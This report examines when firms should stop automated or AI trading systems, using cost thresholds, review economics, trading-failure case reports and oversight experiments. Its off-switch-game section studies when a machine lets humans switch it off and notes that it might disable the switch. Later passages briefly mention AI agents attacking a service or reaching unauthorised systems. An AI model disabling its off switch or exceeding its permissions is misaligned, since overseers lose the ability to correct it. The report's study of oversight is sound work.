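Side effects raise C and reduce L, so they move the threshold quickly. If stopping would cost more than the fault, L is negative and even a certain fault doesn't justify that kind of stop. The overseer then needs a milder intervention, such as a lower limit. In the last row, the firm has prepared a safe state, which makes stopping cheap enough that the overseer can do it on much weaker evidence.

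Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics expects some AI systems to be very disruptive to stop because other systems depend on them to function. He argues in *AI and financial stability* (2025) that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. Some members of an industry group convened by the British authorities raised a similar concern in February, giving the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system and impedes payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Neither source estimates the disruption, so a firm has to make its own estimate for each system.

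The fund's trader might know that the data feed has failed but not whether the system is overselling, so the loss is uncertain even though the fault is not. Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the medical equivalent by setting the probability of disease to one and asking how likely the bad outcome must be to justify treatment. For the trader, suppose that the failed feed might lead to a loss of €1 million, that stopping the system would prevent half of it, and that stopping costs €20,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of the loss exceeds 4% (€20,000 divided by €500,000).

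### Whether to check first

The 2% rule assumes that the overseer can't learn anything more before deciding. A call to the broker would often settle the matter, but a faulty system keeps trading during the call. If it trades €1 million a second and loses 20 basis points of that value, it loses €2,000 a second.

Suppose the call establishes with certainty after t seconds whether there is a fault, and the trader stops the system only if the broker confirms one. The expected cost of checking is p × (€2,000 × t + €20,000), where p is the probability of a fault, while stopping at once costs €20,000. If p is 2%, calling first has a lower expected cost as long as the call takes less than about eight minutes. If p is 50%, the call has to take less than 10 seconds. A trader with strong evidence of a fault should therefore stop first and call afterwards. A pause may be better than either if it is cheap.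 For example, if pausing for a minute costs €500, the trader can pause, call and then decide.

### The off-switch game

These calculations assume that the system will let someone stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to allow this. In the game, a robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting a human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain how good the action is.

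Suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always recognises and blocks a bad action, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot gains 5 by leaving the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

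The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's judgement. A robot that is certain the action will gain 10 learns nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the human might block the action by mistake. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the human decides at random, waiting for the decision is no better than the robot's best choice between acting and switching off, however uncertain the robot is.

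For the cases in between, the paper models a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The human approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more random decisions. When β is 10, the human wrongly blocks 27% of actions that gain 10 but approves fewer than 1% of those that lose 50. An overseer with automation bias could do the opposite and approve nearly everything, including the rare action that causes a large loss. The model may therefore overstate how reliably a human would catch the faults that matter most to a firm.

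The paper also gives a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is σ² times the average rate at which the human's approval rises with the action's value, minus |μ| times the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If approval doesn't rise with value, the first term is zero and the robot has no positive incentive to wait.

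*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) changed the game so that chance first decides how good the action is, and summarized the original result as a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when a human can't distinguish two options of similar value, a machine that is certain of the values always does better by not deferring. A trader whose screen makes good and bad orders look alike is in a similar position to that human.

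The game suggests a way to design machines, but it describes most firms' systems poorly. The fund's execution system follows a schedule and doesn't estimate whether the client would want the next order. Deliberately making a system uncertain also has a drawback, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also noted that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A firm is safer if a stop at the broker or the order gateway works regardless of the system's incentives.

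### When a review is worth having

A firm can use the same numbers to decide whether a person should review each action. The value of a review depends on how many good actions the reviewer blocks and how many bad ones the reviewer lets through.

| Arrangement | Good actions blocked | Bad actions missed | Average value per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Perfect review | 0% | 0% | 9 |
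| Fairly reliable reviewer | 10% | 40% | 6.1 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 10% | 90% | 3.6 |

The fairly reliable reviewer lets through 90% of the good actions, which earns the firm an average of 8.1 per proposed action, and 40% of the bad ones, which costs it 2. The inattentive reviewer keeps the same 8.1 but lets through bad actions costing 4.5, so the firm would do better with no review. A reviewer who blocks 10% of good actions has to catch at least 18% of the bad ones to match having no review. The table leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. The fairly reliable reviewer adds 2.1 per action compared with no review, so the review isn't worthwhile if the reviewer's time costs more than that.

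A reviewer who was useful can become harmful when the AI system improves. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of bad actions from 10% to 1%. The average action is now worth 9.4 without review but 8.7 with the fairly reliable reviewer, because the reviewer still blocks a tenth of the good actions and has few bad ones left to catch. Review could still be worthwhile if the remaining bad actions have become more costly, so a firm needs to repeat the calculation when the system changes.

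Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a general test of this kind for choosing between a person and an automatic control. It compares how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, and accounts for the cost of each error and the probability of a failure. Within the same firm, an automatic limit could be the better choice for fast trading and a person for unusual client requests. Experiments are needed to find out whether real overseers resemble the reliable reviewer or the inattentive one.

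### How much one reviewer can read

A reviewer's error rates also depend on workload. If a system generates 400 alerts a day and each takes three minutes to review, the firm needs 20 staff-hours a day, which would occupy three people for nearly seven hours each.

Alerts also tend to arrive together, since a market shock can trigger many at once. If 100 arrive in an hour, they take five hours to review. With a single reviewer, an alert with 20 ahead of it in the queue waits an hour. The exposure formula includes that wait, so a firm that measures only how quickly staff handle an open alert will underestimate its exposure.

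A firm with too few reviewers has to choose between rushing reviews and leaving some actions unreviewed. Suppose each of the 400 alerts concerns an action like the one in the table, and the firm has only 10 staff-hours. If reviewers spend 90 seconds on each alert and become as unreliable as the inattentive reviewer, the average value is 3.6. If they review 200 properly and let the other 200 through, it is 5.05. They could do better by choosing the 200 with the largest potential losses.

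Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How the central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, go further and argue that experts can't effectively oversee AI at machine speed. They add that in highly competitive markets, firms that take people out of the loop gain an advantage. Neither publication measures reviewers' workloads, but staff can't review every alert if a system generates alerts faster than they can read them.

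### What the models leave out

The stopping rule includes only the firm's own costs, but a fault can hurt others too. If the fault in the first example would cost other people a further €1 million, the threshold for society is 1%, half the firm's own. A firm under competitive pressure has little reason to use the lower figure unless a supervisor requires it.

The rule also treats the cost of a stop as fixed, as though the rest of the market would keep trading. Breeden warns that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Firms that use the same model or data supplier might also stop together, much as some automated traders withdrew during the flash crash of 2010. Each firm would then find fewer buyers for its remaining positions, and a stop that normally costs €20,000 could cost €200,000. No firm can predict this from its own records alone. In *Artificial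 intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) study such interactions with a game-theoretic model, in which AI makes crises faster and more severe partly through its speed and the incentive to act as others do.

When the British industry group returned to the problem in June, its members distinguished two kinds of failure, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). These were contagion that spreads within minutes of a supplier's outage, and shared errors that build up slowly and may become visible only when someone compares several firms. The members suggested simulation exercises to explore how such failures might unfold. Breeden said that the Bank's own simulation work could explore whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide.

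Firms seldom know the probability of a fault, and nobody can tell 1% from 3% by looking at a screen. A firm therefore needs its own record of how many alerts of each type turned out to be faults. IR Magazine reported that two thirds of the proprietary trading firms in a 2012 Chicago Fed study had experienced at least one errant algorithm, but that figure doesn't show how likely today's alert is to be real. Even 100 false alarms in a row would be consistent with a true fault rate of up to about 3%, assuming that the alerts are independent. The firm would need about 150 in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 2%.

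Software that scores alerts may help rank them, but its scores may not be probabilities. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier tends to rank cases correctly but give probability estimates too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding the right cut-off from data, so a firm shouldn't stop a system just because a score passes 0.02. It could check past alerts to find the score above which about 2% were real faults.

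Some harms are also hard to express in money. A client who can't reach an adviser during a crash may suffer worry as well as financial loss, and a firm that repeatedly cuts off its service may lose clients' trust. Elkan allows non-monetary costs, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but the rule still needs all costs on the same scale. The firm can avoid setting an exact price on a harm by calculating how large it would have to be to make a stop unjustified. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cost €1 million if unchecked, and a stop would cost €20,000 and leave 400 clients waiting. The stop avoids an expected loss of €100,000, so it is justified unless the firm values the harm to those clients at more than €80,000, or €200 each.

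## Case reports of late, ignored and harmful stops

Regulators have reconstructed a few trading failures in enough detail to show how long it took to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. The systems involved at Knight Capital, at Citigroup and in the American flash crash of 2010 were conventional algorithms that followed rules written by programmers. These cases are still relevant to AI because the people who had to stop the algorithms relied on alerts, limits and lines of authority, as people overseeing an AI trading system would. The case of the investment manager Two Sigma is closer to current AI. The firm let computer models make investment decisions for clients, and its failure lasted for years.

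### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began when Knight updated the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors.

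The router still held the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The 2012 update then reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

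| Time on 1 August (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts sending emails that mention SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled"; 97 go out before the market opens |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server begins to send child orders without end; senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technology staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading; they remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then develop the same fault |
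| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders |

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $170,000 per second of the fault. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading.

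The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half of warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They concerned separate orders, for trading before the market opened, but resulted from the same mistake.

Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router but very few on orders leaving it, and it did not compare the two. A price cap did not cover the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second.

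Enforcing the limits depended on people watching a screen that did not display them, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff still saw the positions at the open, but they could not quickly tell where the shares had come from because the account mixed positions from several sources. In terms of the exposure formula, detection took very little of the 45 minutes, and working out what was wrong took nearly all of the rest.

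Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause of the fault, but they had no procedure that told them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Instead they tried to repair it in the live market, which could work only if they diagnosed the fault correctly. They removed the new code, which was a reasonable guess because Knight had only just installed it, but the fault was in the old code underneath.

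Firms that use AI can similarly return to an earlier version of a model, but this is safe only if they have tested that version with their current data, tools and settings.

Disconnecting the router, which carried at least 1% of trading in listed American shares, would have made customers wait. The SEC does not estimate what that would have cost. If the loss built up evenly, a stop after 15 minutes would have avoided roughly $300 million of it. Even with only a 10% chance that the router was at fault, such a stop would have been worthwhile unless a needless one cost more than about $33 million. Knight's staff did not know the size of the loss at the time, which is a reason to work out such figures beforehand.

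Knight already had the type of control it needed in one trading group, where some strategies shut down automatically when their profit or loss passed a limit. The firm had also had a warning the previous October, when a desk used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) settled the case, its first under the market access rule, for $12 million.

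### Citigroup, May 2022

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The timeline comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave in markets and towards clients.

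| Time on 2 May (London) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors in-house algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings; the trader overrides the soft blocks and confirms the order |
| 08:56:40 | Selling starts, and 284 alerts about large orders reach the monitoring desk within six seconds |
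| About 09:01 | An index of European shares outside the UK is just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader notices a wrong position in the risk system |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A separate monitoring team reports the problem by email |

The trader checked the order's value before sending it. The field the trader looked at normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

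The pop-up displayed only 18 of its 711 warnings at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll through 40 screens to read them all. The trader could override every soft block without scrolling down. Citigroup had a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million in total, and this order triggered it. But without market data, the warning showed only that the total value could not be found. This warning was also at the bottom of the list, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

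The trader clicked "OK" on a final pop-up showing that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

This was a human-in-the-loop arrangement, but the person approving the order was the one who had made the mistake, and had just seen a number that seemed to confirm the order was right. Traders also seem to have learned to ignore the pop-up. In November 2020, another hedging trade on the same desk had gone wrong after a trader closed the pop-up, which the trader said often appeared because of data and price-limit problems. Internal auditors had found three months earlier that nobody was checking when another group of desks overrode soft blocks in the same order system. None of this proves why the trader clicked through on 2 May, but Citigroup had evidence that the warnings were weak.

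The automatic controls did much better than the people:

| Control | Orders stopped | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Checks on entering the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspensions while the algorithm was selling | 242 | $163 billion |

The seven orders in the middle row failed only because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. Another 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, stayed active until the trader cancelled them. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

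The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so in the 14 minutes before the cancellation it sold less than 1% of what it had received. A faster algorithm would have left Citigroup with a far larger position to buy back.

The desk that took over the monitoring that morning usually looked after external clients' orders. While European shares fell, its staff called trading desks and read newswires to find out why. The PRA notes that alerts in the staff's own monitoring system showed that the orders came from a single desk and trader. The other monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team sent its email 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

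The trader found the error by chance after opening the risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. Detecting the problem had taken more than 10 minutes, and cancelling the order took another three and a half. At the average pace of selling, those last minutes added about $350 million in sales.

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. The block had limited each basket's total value since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by 2022. Citigroup did not extend it to London until 11 days after the incident. Soft blocks are still needed, because a $3.9 billion basket, 67 times the intended size, would still pass the hard block. Citigroup also cut its limit for each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million.

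Another control had weakened. The algorithm suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold for suspending trading from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. On 2 May the algorithm suspended only eight orders. The PRA also found that derivatives traders had changed a limit on the size of automatic quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, and that 31 of these changes raised the limit.

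The PRA describes an earlier failure that looks more like a runaway AI system. In May 2021 one of Citigroup's systems began repeatedly sending orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT support team obtained approval from the trading side and cancelled the original order by hand, which stopped the flow by 14:45. The system had generated 1,066,493 orders by then. At a steady 600 a second, that takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably begun about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

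Citigroup's monitoring staff had received no alert because the check that would have generated it, which looked for repeated orders, was not running. A software bug had disabled it four months earlier, when the firm switched off some checks that duplicated others. A screen with no alerts could therefore mean either that the system was healthy or that nothing was checking it. Testing each system separately would not reliably find such gaps, and the PRA criticised Citigroup for not testing how orders flowed between systems.

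The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total. A person approving trades drafted by an AI agent would be in much the same position as the trader on 2 May. They would see a proposed basket, a list of warnings and a button to continue, perhaps with prices from the same broken feed that the agent used.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At Knight and Citigroup, an earlier stop would have reduced the harm. During the flash crash, many firms stopped their own systems promptly, which made the market worse.

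*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes an investigation of the crash by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. The two commissions took no position on their staff's conclusions. According to the staff, a fund manager used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The manager set the algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If volume doubled from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, its sales would rise from 900 to 1,800, even if most of the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Earlier that year, a sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken the manager more than five hours.

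According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Investors trading for longer-term reasons sold 80,000 contracts in all and bought only 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the exchange operator CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The algorithm, which was the largest seller, kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on it stopping.

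Slides from a joint CFTC and SEC meeting later that month (CFTC and SEC, 2010) also show the rebound starting at the pause. The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, but with only one event we cannot rule out that prices were about to turn anyway.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy them had systems that paused automatically when prices moved past a set threshold, which gave staff time to check the data and the firm's risk. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but many firms paused at about the same time, and some then stayed out of the market or offered worse prices when they returned.

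Suppose 10 firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares, the first at £10.00, the next at £9.99 and so on down to £9.91. Someone who sells 3,000 shares gets at least £9.98 for each. If the eight firms with the best prices pause, the first 2,000 shares sell at £9.92 and £9.91, and the last 1,000 sell at the next bid, however low. On 6 May the next bid was sometimes a stub quote, a placeholder price as low as one cent at which the firm quoting it never expected to trade. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that about 8,000 equities fell by between 5% and 15%. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few moments before.

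A firm that stops its own system withdraws its bids and leaves everyone else's sell orders in place. An exchange that pauses a market holds back buyers and sellers together, which gives buyers time to return before anyone sells at a bad price. This works best if the pause covers the whole market, as it could for E-Mini contracts, which traded only at CME. American shares traded on many exchanges, and when the New York Stock Exchange used its own mechanism to slow trading in a share, the others did not have to follow. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' preliminary hypothesis that these slowdowns made matters worse.

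*The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides, cites a survey in which over 80% of American retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to the crash. Its analysis of E-Mini trading records found that high-frequency traders had behaved as they did on the previous three days and had not caused the crash. This analysis covers the futures market, so it does not show how much the firms' pauses contributed to the fall in individual shares.

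An official advisory committee concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The SEC also worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

### China's circuit breakers, January 2016

A market-wide stop can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. Both halts triggered on 4 January, the rule's first day. They triggered again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days.

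The usual explanation is that the thresholds encouraged selling as prices approached them. Once the index had fallen by 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had a reason to hurry. Share prices were already falling for other reasons, so nobody can say how much of the drop the rule caused. Traders in the E-Mini had no such reason to hurry, because a five-second pause could not lock them in overnight. An automated adviser that announced it would suspend sales after a 7% fall might similarly encourage its clients to rush to sell before the suspension.

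### Two Sigma, 2019 to 2023

Two Sigma manages money with computer models that forecast prices and decide what to buy and sell. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, employees had recognised weaknesses in the controls over those models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Some staff could change the settings of live models without approval. One employee altered more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make trades for clients that it would not otherwise have made. The firm repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out and paid $90 million in penalties.

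In September 2025 the SEC brought a case against the employee, Jian Wu, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he manipulated the models to collect millions of dollars in pay. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, described him as a fugitive, so the allegations remain untested.

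Stempel reports for Reuters that, according to the authorities, Wu earned $23.5 million in 2022. The alleged scheme began to come to light in 2023, when colleagues noticed that his models' results were more closely correlated with those of other models than expected. A firm that combines many models wants their forecasts to differ somewhat, since two models with the same forecast double the bet without adding information. Wu then allegedly made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones.

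An emergency stop would not have helped here. The altered models went on placing ordinary-looking trades, and some funds gained from the changes, so nobody had a reason to stop the models on any given day. The problem became visible only when someone compared models with each other over time.

The exposure formula still applies, but here the harm built up slowly and the delay was very long. Most of the delay was decision time, because Two Sigma knew about the weakness for more than four years before it acted. The firm could have used routine controls, such as restricting who could change a live model, recording every change and comparing the live settings with the approved ones each night. The nightly comparison would have given someone the chance to question an unauthorised change within about a day.

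The same gap could exist for any AI system whose behaviour depends on stored settings, including a firm's written instructions to an AI agent. A small change to those instructions could shift thousands of recommendations without making any of them look absurd.

### No public AI case from 2025 or 2026

No regulator or investment firm appears to have published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which a firm stopped or failed to stop an AI system that was going wrong. Wu was charged in 2025, but over earlier conduct, and the allegation is that a person altered models. The life insurer whose AI agents tried to reach unauthorised systems was running a test. OpenAI, whose agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, is an AI developer, not an investment firm.

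The gap may exist because investment firms still give AI systems little freedom to trade, because their controls caught failures early, or because they kept incidents private. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations hold, and it lags well behind events. The SEC published its findings on Knight 14 months after the fault. Citigroup's million repeated orders of May 2021 appeared in the PRA's notice three years later, as background to a different incident. On that timescale, an AI failure in 2026 might not become public until 2029.

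### Why successful stops stay out of sight

Case reports cannot show what share of stops succeed, or whether people or automatic limits succeed more often, because regulators publish detailed accounts mainly when they punish a firm or when a whole market has failed. If a trader halts a faulty algorithm after 10 seconds, regulators have nothing to punish and the firm has little reason to publicise the fault.

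Citigroup's hard blocks and other automatic checks stopped about 94% of the erroneous basket by value. The public knows this only because some of the rest reached the market. The New York desk's block on large baskets had been in place for nine years by then, but neither British regulator reports how many errors that block had caught or how many legitimate trades it had delayed.

Needless stops are just as hard to find, because a firm that disconnects a healthy system for 10 minutes may annoy its clients and lose some business but will rarely face an investigation. Enforcement cases mostly describe firms that waited too long. That could be because firms nearly always do, but the cases would look the same if firms usually stopped at the right time and regulators wrote up the exceptions.

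Investigators also know the outcome of the events they review. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented its losses if it had included the 97 emails in its monitoring. This is plausible, but the SEC does not report how many similar emails the system sent on an ordinary morning. A simple count would have made a good alarm if the system usually sent none, but even a diligent reader could have missed these emails if it usually sent thousands.

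Settlements limit the record further. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the SEC's findings. The FCA (2024) reported that Citigroup had not disputed its findings and had received a 30% discount for settling. These published findings are good evidence of what the systems did and when, because they draw on time-stamped records. They contain much less about what people were thinking, and neither notice on Citigroup explains why a trader at an experienced firm accepted a total of $196 billion.

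## Experiments on people who oversee automated systems

Investigators can reconstruct what Citigroup's trader clicked on, but they can't repeat that morning with a different screen. Experimenters can make a similar comparison by planting a fault, or giving advice whose quality they know, and counting how many people notice, judge it correctly and act.

People who oversee automated systems can rely on them too much or too little. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to miss problems the system did not flag (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion leads them to override good advice. Reducing one can worsen the other, since a trader who learns to distrust every order will also block good ones.

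### Noticing a fault

The experiment closest to overseeing an AI agent comes from software development. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, test it, edit it or question the agent before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done.

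Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. With so few people, the true rates could plausibly be from 16% to 44% in the first round and from 36% to 67% in the second. Most of those who missed a defect did not realize it. In 34 of 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The table shows how far the participants got with the silent defects.

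| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Few of the missed defects were due to idleness. In one task, the agent's code should have totalled a member's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it. In five cases, a participant ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant.

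The earlier calculation of a review's value assumed that one action in ten loses 50 and the rest gain 10, which averages 4 per action without review. We can use the share of silent defects that participants fixed as the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer also blocks 10% of good actions, the average rises to 4.5 with the first-round catch rate and 5.7 with the second-round rate. The first-round gain of 0.5 per action would barely cover the cost of the reviewers' time.

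Programming skill seemed to help people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a firm shouldn't assume that staff who use agents every day are good at checking them.

A visible failure may also make people more attentive, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

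### Judging the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

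One group decided without AI. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups how their AI treated gender and nationality.

Most participants would have earned more by consistently following either AI than they did by using their own judgement. Even when one applicant had a clearly higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The groups with an AI earned no more than the group without one, and participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

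Even this weak influence changed participants' choices. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The reversal on gender suggests some of both, because people who ignored most of the useful advice were still influenced by some of the discriminatory advice.

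Participants were paid for choosing a productive applicant but not for fairness, so the experiment does not show how people would perform if their job were to stop discrimination. In later interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether they had been right.

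Investors who are free to reject an algorithm's advice tend to partly follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from an AI model and could revise their own. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive portfolio had put 30 percentage points more into risky products, participants who saw it would have ended up with about 11 points more in those products than participants who saw the conservative one. The estimate was stable across several statistical methods, and the researchers could rule out both no influence and full influence.

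Four fifths of the savers changed something, and 95% of those moved towards the advice. Their portfolios became riskier or safer depending on which recommendation they received, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk. Neither recommendation was a mistake, so the experiment measures how much advice influences people, not whether they can recognise bad advice.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an online experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisers who were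 paid to persuade had significantly less effect.

This is a problem for an automated adviser that relies on clients to approve its recommendations, because the client may be the person least able to find the error. People may also value algorithmic advice before they know whether it is any good. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two stock-forecasting experiments in which participants paid most for advice from an algorithm, although its forecasts were no better than those of experts or peers.

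Professionals did better in a field experiment at a large German savings bank. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave bankers the final say over investment advice from a machine-learning model. The bankers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality did not suffer. This is evidence against the fear that staff who can override a model will spoil good output, though the bankers' changes also brought no clear gain in quality.

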